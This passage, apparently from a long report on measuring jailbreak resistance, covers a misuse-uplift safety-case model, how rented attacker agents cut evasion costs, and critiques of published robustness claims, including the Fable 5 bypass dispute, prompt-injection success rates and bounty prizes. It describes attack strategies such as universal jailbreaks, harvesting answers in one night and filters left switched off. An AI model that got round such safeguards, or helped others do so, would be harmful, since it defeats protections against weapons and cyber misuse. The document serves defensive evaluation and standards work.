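Here a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful attempt, f(t) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) the chance of success after investing time t. The paper's formula for R(none) uses the curve for the unprotected assistant, but under the paper's definitions it should use p_none. As printed, the formula would make uplift negative whenever safeguards slowed anyone down.

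Experts estimate a, D, f and p_none, and use tests of the assistant without safeguards to estimate p_unprotected. The evasion-cost curve supplies the last piece:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per day, and E(r) is the time they need to evade safeguards for r requests. An attacker with r answers has the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but safeguards delay those answers by E(r).

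Suppose that an attempt needs 100 requests at 5 a day, which takes 20 days. Evasion at 3 hours per request adds 300 hours, or 37.5 eight-hour days, for a total of 57.5. Attackers invest 14 days plus a further time that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days. The share willing to work for at least t days is then

e^(−(t − 14)/30)

Suppose also that the project takes 90 days without an assistant, that attackers make five attempts a year, and that 2% of finished projects succeed, each causing $1 billion of damage. Each additional percentage point of attackers who finish then adds $1 million to the expected yearly damage. The developer sets its threshold at an uplift of $20 million. All these figures are invented, and those in the table are rounded after the calculation.

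| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who finish | Expected yearly damage | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 90 | 8% | $8 million | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 82% | $82 million | $74 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 57.5 | 23% | $23 million | $16 million |
| With safeguards, after a universal jailbreak that costs two days once | 22 | 77% | $77 million | $69 million |

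The safeguards pass only if few attackers can get a universal jailbreak. If each novice has a chance d of finding one with two days' work, the uplift in millions of dollars is about 16 + 53d, which exceeds 20 once d is above 8%. This d is the probability in a budget claim for a research budget of two days. By the method of the previous section, testers would need about 34 separate two-day searches, all unsuccessful, to show with 95% confidence that d is low enough. After five failed searches, at the same confidence level, d could still be as high as 45% and the uplift as high as $39 million.

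### The claims and the one-month rule

The top claim of the safety case is that the assistant does not add risk above a threshold, T. It depends on three others:

- The assistant can push risk above T only by helping novices with the kind of project that the developer studied.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk from such projects stays below T.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

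The developer supports the claim about risk from such projects by arguing that the requests are representative, that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the real ones, and that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. It also argues that its testers are on average more capable than novices and have at least the same resources, and that its estimates of ban costs and uplift are cautious.

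Safeguards that pass testing before release may fail later, because far more people are then attacking them. The developer therefore keeps testing after release. If it predicts from the results that risk will exceed T, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

Clymer and colleagues check this deadline with a simulation. Attempts start at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Attackers who are partway through keep their progress and continue as fast as they would with an unprotected assistant. With the paper's example settings, the annualized risk reaches the threshold three months after the jailbreak. A developer who needs one month to respond therefore has about two months to notice the jailbreak.

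The authors call the one-month figure arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on their settings. In the same kind of simulation with the figures in the table above, uplift reaches the threshold in about six days. Attackers who started 46 days before the jailbreak appeared already have about 81 answers. They spend two days getting the jailbreak and four days on the remaining requests, so they finish after 52 days instead of 57.5. About 28% of attackers are willing to work that long, which is enough to bring the uplift to $20 million, so a one-month response would be much too slow. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak does not attract more attackers. If the number of attempts doubled, expected damage would too.

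### When a novice can rent an attacker

The assumption that testers are more capable than novices seems safe when everyone works by hand. If a skilled tester needs 3 hours per answer, a novice probably needs longer. But a novice who rents an automated attacker relies much less on their own skill. In the example, the uplift exceeds the threshold once evasion takes less than about 2.6 hours per answer, so an agent need only make the novice 14% faster than the testers. At 30 minutes per answer, 66% of attackers finish and the uplift is $59 million.

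Even this may underestimate the problem, because the uplift model includes only the attacker's time. If the agent works overnight, evasion takes almost none of the novice's time, and the result is close to having no safeguards. The attacker then spends mainly money. At $10 per answer, 100 answers cost $1,000, and the novices in the paper have up to $30,000. A developer facing such attackers needs to estimate how much money and how many days they would spend.

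Clymer and colleagues also treat attempts as independent. But if someone publishes a method, evasion becomes easier for everyone at once. The simulation covers a sudden universal jailbreak, but the jailbreak changes the main risk estimate only if testers learn of it.

Another assumption is that attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from making more. But a novice with a jailbreak and an agent could ask all 100 questions in one night and save the answers, and would still have them if the jailbreak were patched the next morning. This won't work for every project, since later questions often depend on how the earlier steps went.

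| Claim | How automated attacks weaken it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Testers are more capable than novices | An agent may evade safeguards faster than an expert working by hand | Give testers the best agents a novice could rent |
| The estimate of ban costs is cautious | An agent can practice on a stand-in model and trigger fewer bans | Repeat the ban test with agents |
| The uplift model is cautious | Attackers can spend money instead of time, share methods and save answers | Add a budget in dollars and limit requests |
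| Tests bound the risk a month ahead | A new agent or published method lowers many attackers' costs at once | Test continuously, and again whenever a strong new agent appears |
| The developer responds in time | Agents can use a jailbreak heavily before the fix and then look for another | Patch faster and prepare emergency limits on access |

The method already allows *agents in the red team*, because Clymer and colleagues let testers use other AI models, black markets and a cash budget. But the developer has to make sure that testers use these resources, and the choice of testers also matters. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, concludes that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A developer that relied only on its weaker testers would overestimate the budget needed for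 evasion.

Continuous testing finds breaks sooner. An agent can repeat part of the red team's search every day at low cost, but it may keep missing the same weaknesses.

Faster patching works well against attackers who make five requests a day. If a jailbreak lasts one day, it gives them five answers and saves 15 hours of evasion, slightly less than the 16 hours needed to develop it. Faster patching does little against attackers who collect all their answers at once. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives some evidence of how fast patching can be. The company trained a filter on variations of jailbreaks from the first half of a red-teaming exercise, and the attack success rate on the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deployment could take days. False alarms on one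 set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Both halves came from the same exercise, so the result may not hold against an agent that looks for a different kind of attack.

*Access limits* can restore some of the lost time. If each user can get only two relevant answers a day, 100 answers take 50 days. Even with an agent that needs 30 minutes per answer, only 24% of attackers finish, almost the same as before they had agents. But the developer can't count requests that its filters fail to recognize, so the limit would have to cover a whole subject, which would frustrate legitimate researchers. Attackers could also get around it by opening several accounts. A developer could instead reserve the subject for users it has vetted.

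### Where the method does not fit

Clymer and colleagues describe their formulas as a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and advise caution when a decision depends on the details. The number of attempts per year is especially hard to know. If it were ten instead of five, the uplift in the example would be $31 million and the same safeguards would fail. Choosing cautious values for every input only partly solves the problem, because it can raise false alarms and burden developers for no benefit.

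A developer also has to judge how much of a project each jailbreak makes possible. When Anthropic proposed a framework for cyber jailbreaks in 2026, it noted that there was no agreed way to describe their severity. A representative set of requests is also hard to write if a project can be carried out in many ways. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless uses, on the theory that an attacker who fails at these will fail at the rest.

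The method works badly when a few answers can cause serious harm. If the project in the example needed only three requests, evasion would add nine hours, and every attacker would finish. The developer would also have no time to respond. The paper leaves such fast threats as an open question, and AI agents make them more common. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If an attacker got one such task past the safeguards, the model might carry out the rest of the attack on its own.

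The method also suits prompt injection poorly, because the first successful email already does the damage. A safety case for the email assistant would more naturally multiply the expected number of attacks by their chance of success and the harm from each leak. The method doesn't apply at all to open-weight models, because the developer can't ban users, patch copies or withdraw access.

### What laboratories have published

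Anthropic has published the closest real equivalents, but they don't contain an uplift calculation like this one. Its 2025 safeguards report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons similarly argues that attackers would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so the main danger is a universal jailbreak that stays available. But Anthropic wrote that it could not make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophe. It instead set itself the qualitative standard of putting "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm. It also acknowledged that its protection was weaker against threats that need little guidance.

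The report gives one figure that could go into such a model. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. That is a serious obstacle for an attacker who needs help throughout a project, but an attacker who can save all the answers in a day needs only one such day, and the chance of getting one depends on how the days are spread. If each day had an independent 10% chance of an available jailbreak, a 20-day project would include at least one such day 88% of the time. The figure would be 29% if the jailbreaks came in a single ten-day stretch every hundred days.

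Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The company knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025, but fixing the ones it found privately had taken longer than hoped. Another possible input for an uplift model is the report's trial of planning for biological weapons, in which people using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. Anthropic has not published a risk figure that combines this result with the cost of evasion, but both reports are redacted, so it may have calculations that it has not released.

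OpenAI's framework also relies on judgment. An internal group uses a report on the safeguards' effectiveness to decide whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star", but its guidelines concern training runs rather than misuse by customers.

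Anthropic's experience also shows how the claim that safeguards will stay in place can fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological-weapons filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. Mowshowitz explains that this traffic carried an "internal use" flag. These users could get past the filters without effort, even if the red team had needed a long time to do so. Clymer and colleagues support the claim with the developer's own commitments and the small chance that an outsider would remove the safeguards, but neither rules out such a mistake. By February 2026, Anthropic was regularly sending identical test prompts to three platforms to check that its filters worked on each. A developer could extend this check to every route to the model,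 including those its own contractors use.

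## Judging the effort figures that laboratories and governments publish

Laboratories and government testers rarely publish a full research budget. They usually give one figure, such as the hours testers spent or the share of attacks a model refused. Readers can see how much is missing by comparing that figure with the ten budget entries listed earlier. Published claims also differ in what they count as a break, which can matter more than the hours spent.

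### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes filters that block answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters learn from examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. To test a prototype, the researchers invited 405 people to a bounty program and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and their pay depended on how many answers they got.

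Nobody found a universal jailbreak in "over 3,000 estimated hours". The researchers estimated the hours from usage logs, calibrated with the testers' own reports, and got a mean of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the headline figure is cautious. But divided equally among all 405 invitees, the mean estimate is less than 12 hours each, too little for a long search.

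The result also depends on the pass mark. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. When the answers had to be about as detailed as an unrestricted model's, no tester got more than six. A developer who required answers to only "most of the questions" might have had to report a break.

One tester did seem to succeed at first, because a programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues blamed the surrounding software and did not count this as a failure of the filters. That is fair in a test of the filters, but a real attacker could have used the error.

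The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version raised the refusal rate in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% without the filters. The 3,000-hour figure therefore applies to the prototype, not to the later version with the low refusal rate.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public test with eight levels. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four of them passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak. This is consistent with the earlier result. After 3,000 hours without a break, the bound for searches that find none allows three or four breaks in another 3,700 hours.

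### The UK institute's jailbreak times

The UK AI Security Institute reports how long its experts took to succeed, which is easier to interpret than a report of hours spent without success. In the comparison behind the 40-fold rise mentioned earlier, the experts took 10 minutes to succeed against the first system and over 7 hours against the second.

These times measure different kinds of work. The expert found and applied a publicly known weakness on the first system, but had to develop a new universal jailbreak on the second. The 10-minute figure excludes the work of discovering the public weakness, so part of the 40-fold increase comes from having to develop a new attack instead of finding an existing one.

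The 7-hour figure also applies only to biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. The institute found that other kinds of harmful request often took much less time, even on the same model. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems from other providers, and experts broke open-weight models very quickly. In data from a public attack contest, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute thinks the developer's investment in defenses matters most. A buyer therefore can't assume that the time measured for one model and one kind of harm applies to others.

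The institute does not name the two systems or describe the experts' tools and access. Access can shorten a search considerably. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, model versions without some guardrails, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so testers could examine the others separately. An outsider working by hand would probably need longer than testers with this much help.

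A published effort figure may also describe safeguards that have since changed, as in the institute's 2026 test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI released the model with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, so the six-hour figure applies only to the safeguards before those updates.

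The next model, GPT-5.6, did no better in testing before launch. Penligent, a security company, cites OpenAI's system card as reporting that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 adds filters that block many cybersecurity requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

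Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes "thousands of hours" of testing by its own staff, the US government, the UK institute and private organizations. Anthropic reported that none of these testers had found a universal jailbreak, and that more than 1,000 hours of external bounty testing had not found one either. It did not promise to stop every jailbreak, but aimed to make them either narrow or, if universal, "very expensive to produce".

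This resembles a budget claim, but the statement gives no figure for the expense. It also doesn't break down the hours by tester or specify whether the testers used AI agents. Anthropic also reports on internal and external red-teaming in the model's system card, but most people following the dispute saw only the total hours. Large totals have not settled such disputes before. An OpenAI spokesperson said GPT-5 had undergone about 5,000 hours of testing, but after its release in August 2025, at least three groups said they had jailbroken it, as SC Media reported.

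Two challenges to Fable 5 followed within days. The first came from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that Pliny had overcome only the model's own refusals, which Anthropic said is possible with nearly all language models, and that the separate filters still worked. Anthropic also said that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information, already public. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because the evidence consists of Pliny's screenshots and Anthropic's own review.

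The second challenge had much larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards, and Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

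Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards, but calls the bypass minor. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past them yields nothing dangerous. It places Amazon's result within this safety margin. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code.

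The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that these particular answers gave attackers little new help, but weaker evidence about the method, which might have produced something more dangerous against a harder target. Anthropic says the method gave access to only one kind of behavior, but its account doesn't describe how hard it tried to get more. Anthropic's list of activities that Fable 5 should block, published after the model's return, includes exploit development, so the exploit code looks like a failure of the filters even if other models could have written it.

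Anthropic's strongest point is that it predicted such jailbreaks at launch. It argued that developers could release almost no models if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw one. According to Anthropic, US government researchers who tested the safeguards before and after the change agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. The government gave no details of its concern in its original letter, so Anthropic's account is the main public source for both sides of the argument.

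Whether Fable 5 "broke" depends on which of these definitions a reader accepts:

| Definition of a break | Pliny's claim | Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives an answer that its safeguards should block | Yes, according to Pliny; no, according to Anthropic | Yes |
| The answer gives an attacker more than other available models would | No, according to Anthropic | No, according to Anthropic |
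| One method unlocks a whole class of harmful requests | No, according to Anthropic | No, according to Anthropic |

0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* adds a third challenge. 0DIN, which runs a bounty program for AI systems, says it had collected eleven jailbreaks of Fable 5 before the Amazon case became public. It has a commercial interest in showing that its researchers find jailbreaks. The count is also hard to weigh without knowing which definition each jailbreak meets.

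The government lifted its restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time, though it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The 99% figure is for a fixed attack that developers trained the filter to stop.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, with levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Evaluators score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores:

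- **Capability gain:** How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** On how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** Once someone knows the method, how much effort and skill does it take to produce a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** How easily can an attacker obtain the method?

The last two roughly correspond to the execution budget and the research budget. Evaluators are allowed to raise the resulting level, for example if the developer can't fix the weakness soon, but not to lower it.

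If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner already detects the flaw. A severity rating therefore needs a date, as a research budget does.

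The Amazon case would probably be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that other models could do the same. That is a reasonable way to rank threats, but it makes the rating depend on competitors' safeguards. If another company releases a capable model with weak protection, jailbreaks of Fable 5 are rated less severe even though Fable 5 hasn't improved.

AI agents cause two further problems for the scale. It rates ease of weaponization by human effort and skill, and Anthropic's earlier outline gave a low score to a method that needs many retries, but an agent can retry all night without help. For discoverability, a method scores zero if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. But secrecy doesn't stop someone else's agent from finding the same method in an afternoon. Evaluators could reduce this second problem by recording which agent the discoverer used, and how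 many hours and tokens it took.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's most prominent robustness figure for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a refusal rate. OpenAI announced that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), these numbers come from a fixed set of prompts, which OpenAI ran without the filters that protect the product. The figures therefore describe only one layer of the defense that customers would face. Attacker models wrote the prompts to get past GPT models, and OpenAI says the set was designed to jailbreak earlier ones, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. The effect may be even larger in one set of biological requests, where Sol refused 5.8% and Astra 97.3%.

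Astra has probably still improved a good deal. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. OpenAI also tested Astra with attackers that adjust to the model's answers over a conversation, and these differed considerably from the ones in training. The model passes this test only if it gives no harmful help in any of n attempts. OpenAI calls n the "attacker budget", but it is an execution budget, since it doesn't include the work of building the attackers. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test.

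OpenAI comes closer to stating a research budget in its account of automated red-teaming, which tested the model together with its safeguards. One part of this work used about 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, which would cost $200,000 to $400,000 at an assumed $1 to $2 an hour. The figure covers only the computation of the model under test and excludes that of the attacking models, which did the research. OpenAI names one of its attackers, GPT-Red, and says that more efficient attackers now achieve more with the same computation. It also says that much of its internal red-teaming had access to the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which outsiders lack.

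These searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI took steps to block them. But the system card doesn't give the number of jailbreaks or the amount of computing that each one took. The total alone therefore doesn't show how much computing was needed to break the safeguards before the fix. The first jailbreak could have appeared after 500 GPU-hours or after 150,000. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter document published the same day, mentions the automated red-teaming without giving any figure.

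Four private organizations also tested the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behavior to count, and OpenAI then checked how much of the model's skill at developing exploits remained. The organizations could see which stage of the defense had blocked each request, which made it easier to look for weak points. OpenAI does not report how many hours they worked, how many people took part or which agents they used.

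### Prompt injection by number of attempts

Developers have begun to report how often prompt injection succeeds over repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared the disclosures of three developers and found that only Anthropic had published success rates for 1 to 200 attempts. To show why such rates matter, the article cites an outside test of an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, in which jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% in longer conversations.

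OpenAI now gives some results of this kind. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 prompt injections selected from its attack contests. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks date from contests held up to April 2026, about five months before Astra's release. Trying an old attack 15 times takes a larger execution budget than trying it once, but it involves no research against Astra.

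In OpenAI's own test, which used its GPT-Red attacks, the share of injections that failed rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. OpenAI also trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach, so the Astra figure may overstate its resistance to a different kind of attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.21% success rate would have an even chance of at least one success after about 330 attempts.

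Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. This helps a buyer compare models under the same test, but it doesn't show how much a successful attack would cost. Anthropic also tested two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for prompt-injection robustness.

### What bounty prizes show

A bounty prize can serve as a rough market price for a break, but the known prizes for universal jailbreaks are small. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in the first test of Constitutional Classifiers and $20,000 in the public one. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a prize of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated version of the classifiers, which protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

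An expert who charges $150 an hour could justify 100 hours of work for a guaranteed $15,000, but only 10 hours for a one-in-ten chance of winning it. For $25,000, the figures are about 167 and 17 hours. An unclaimed prize therefore suggests that experts did not expect to succeed quickly. It is weak evidence about attackers who would spend several hundred hours, or about the novices in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, who have up to $30,000, more than any of these prizes.

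People clearly don't work only for the expected prize. If one winner had collected the full $15,000 in the first test, that would have been about $3 for each of the 4,720 hours testers spent. Some may have worked for reputation or out of curiosity, and others may have overestimated their chances. A report should include both the prize and the hours, because they give very different impressions of how much effort the filters withstood.

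Anthropic chose the prizes, and the three tests covered different questions or versions, so the increase from $15,000 to $25,000 doesn't show that jailbreaks became two-thirds more expensive to find. The $20,000 prize is the most informative because someone found a universal jailbreak while it was on offer, which means at least one person was willing to do the work for that price or less. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened another program for reporting cyber jailbreaks, but its announcements gave no prize that could serve as a price.

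### The claims compared

Of the claims in the table, only OpenAI's account of automated red-teaming includes both a named attacking model and a figure for computing.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | Stated | Missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, first test | Hours without a universal jailbreak | 405 invitees, 3,242 to 7,417 hours, prize, ten questions and pass mark | AI tools and computing that testers used |
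| Two systems tested by the UK institute | Time to a universal jailbreak | 10 minutes and over 7 hours of expert time; whether the attack was new | Names of the systems, testers' tools and access |
| GPT-5.5 | Time to a universal jailbreak | Six hours; success on every cyber request supplied | Whether the final safeguards stop the attack |
| Fable 5, Anthropic's June statements | Hours without a universal jailbreak | "Thousands of hours" and the kinds of tester | Hours per tester, agents, computing, and the cost meant by "very expensive" |
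| Astra, cyber refusal rate | Fixed attacks | 91.5% refused, source of the prompts, product filters off | Effort spent on writing the prompts |
| Astra, automated red-teaming | Search that found jailbreaks | GPT-Red, about 200,000 GPU-hours for the tested model, privileged access | Attackers' computing, number of jailbreaks and cost of each |
| Astra, private testers | Search without a qualifying jailbreak | Four organizations, their access and the criteria | Hours, people, agents and cost |
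| Astra, Gray Swan test | Fixed attacks with repeated attempts | 1,810 attacks, 15 attempts, 8.5% success | Effort spent on writing the attacks |

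## Whether to require a stated budget, and what standards could say

Few published robustness claims include enough detail to work out the attacker's research budget, so conferences and regulators could make authors state it. A mild rule would require only disclosure, even if the figure is zero. A stricter rule would set a minimum amount of attack research, and the strictest would block a paper or product if an attack succeeds within a certain budget. Most of the objections below apply much more to the two stricter rules than to disclosure.

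### The argument for a requirement

Reviewers could hardly demand a tailored attack on every new defense when such attacks required scarce experts. Agents can now do part of this work for a few dollars to a few thousand dollars, and attackers can rent the same agents. An author who tests only against fixed attacks has therefore skipped an affordable test that is more likely to find a weakness. *Claudini* argues that automated attack research should be the minimum test, and that robustness claims for a defense that fails it are not credible.

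Surviving a test is good evidence only if a weak defense would probably have failed it. Suppose that a share s of new defenses is strong, that strong defenses survive every test, and that a test breaks a share b of the weak ones. The chance that a surviving defense is strong is then

s / [s + (1 − s)(1 − b)]

The table uses invented values of b and assumes that one new defense in five is strong.

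| Test survived | Share of weak defenses the test breaks | Chance that a survivor is strong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% |
| Fixed attacks | 10% | 22% |
| Agent with a small budget | 60% | 38% |
| Agent with a large budget | 90% | 71% |

Here, passing fixed attacks adds almost no evidence of robustness, because authors tend to adjust their defenses until they pass. Surviving the agents' attacks adds much more, but over a quarter of the defenses that survive even the large budget are still weak. Automated research therefore works as a minimum test, not as proof of robustness.

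Requiring a stated budget would change common practice. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of agent security use a fixed attack strategy and that most don't report how often the defense blocks legitimate actions. A rule on budgets should therefore also require authors to report usefulness.

### Objections to a requirement

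*Results change with the agent.* Next year's agents will achieve more with the same money, so results from different years will not be comparable. Agents already differed widely in *Claudini*, although the difference was much smaller when the researchers ran the agents' methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, where Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 reached 100% success and GPT-5.5 reached 92%. A reviewer would have called the defense broken with any of the three. Verdicts will differ more for defenses that are harder to break, so a standard could ask for two runs, one with a fixed open-weight agent that anyone can rerun years later and one with the best agent on sale. The objection is a good reason not to rank defenses from different years by raw score, but leaving the agent out of the report would only hide how much the results depend on it.

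*Small groups cannot afford the test.* A search by agents alone, as in the email example, costs $4,000, which is a lot for a graduate student, and a strong claim would need dozens of them. Smaller tests can still be useful. Scionis and colleagues built sets of attacks on image classifiers for several query budgets and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 defenses. With 4,000 queries, their attacks did at least as well on 12 of the 13 defenses under one measure of image alteration, but on only eight under another. With 12,000 queries, they did at least as well on all 13 under the second measure. A high minimum budget for everyone would therefore be a mistake. A group that spent $200 can report that amount and make a smaller claim. For products, the minimum should depend more on the possible harm than on the size of the company, because a dangerous model is no safer when a small company makes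 it.

One objection to requiring a stated budget is that attacks are often discovered suddenly. No budget stated in advance would have predicted the sudden break of SIKE. This objection is correct, and no wording of the claim removes it. A budget describes how much work failed to find a break, so a standard should not let authors write that a system "would cost $34,000 to break" unless somebody has broken it for that amount. Tests with fixed attacks are no better at predicting sudden breaks. Where a single break could be disastrous, the developer also needs a plan for responding to one, or a design that limits what a successful attacker can do.

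*Developers will train against the standard agent.* They have probably already done something similar with fixed attacks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on somewhat older models because newer ones had likely been trained on a widely used injection template. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) suggests that such training can miss attacks that corrupt the data an agent relies on. In its tests, 935 existing injections that give the agent instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against an agent with no added defense, while the data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time.

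An agent that invents a new attack for each defense is harder to train against than a template, but a developer can still learn which attacks it tends to use. The final test should therefore include at least one agent that the developer did not use in training, preferably one chosen by somebody else. OpenAI similarly kept one attacker out of Astra's training. With this safeguard, training against the standard agent could even improve robustness, as adversarial training did for image classifiers.

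*Publishing an attack budget tells attackers how much effort to plan for.* This objection justifies delaying some figures, but not keeping them secret permanently. The risk depends on what the developer publishes. If the developer reports that 200 hours of work failed, attackers learn that a break may take longer, which will discourage some and could lead others to plan a longer search. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks expensive enough to deter realistic attackers, and attackers must know about the expense to be deterred by it. Publishing the effort behind a successful attack is riskier while the weakness remains open, particularly if the attack took little effort. The developer can delay that figure until after the fix, or publish only the category of attacker that the system resists.

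*White-box results may not carry over to deployed systems.* Ehghaghi and colleagues found that strings optimized on one model may rarely work on another. A white-box break of a paper's defense therefore doesn't show that outsiders could break a commercial product that uses it. It is more informative when a defense survives white-box attacks, because that result also covers attackers with less access. Automated research no longer depends on white-box access, and *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) applies it to agents in production. A good standard would require white-box tests for papers, to check whether the idea is sound. It would require laboratories to test the complete product, with the access that the threat model gives the attacker.

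### What fixed benchmarks are still good for

A developer who changes a filter every week needs to know the same day whether an old jailbreak works again. Rerunning a fixed collection of attacks is a quick and easy way to check, and it tests every version the same way. A new search by an agent would be slower, and luck in the search could change the result.

Fixed tests also help science. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers work on narrow, precisely defined problems, such as small changes to images, because progress on them is measurable. They also want each paper to state whether it studies a real security risk or tries to advance scientific understanding. A paper that tries to advance understanding should not have to meet a standard designed for products unless it claims to protect one.

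A fixed benchmark can also show that a defense makes an agent useless, which an attacking agent has no reason to look for. Only 6 of the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require this and include harmless instructions from third parties, such as a request to log in before paying. Defenses that had barely reduced agents' performance on AgentDojo stopped agents from doing their work on these tasks. For example, an agent running on GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks without a defense and none with Protect AI's detector. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models, so the benchmark is better evidence about usefulness than about security.

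Fixed benchmarks and research budgets therefore answer different questions, and a standard can require both.

### Guarantees that hold against any method

If a proof covers every attack of a certain kind, it holds however long the attacker searches, so B in the budget form of a claim can be unlimited. But every proof has assumptions, and the attacker can look for an attack that falls outside them.

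Erase-and-Check, a defense against jailbreaks, has a simple proof. It runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the defense treats the prompt as harmful. When an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request. The defense therefore catches such prompts at least as often, on average, as the filter catches plain harmful requests, whatever the suffix. Its designers reported certified accuracies of 92% and 99% with two filters.

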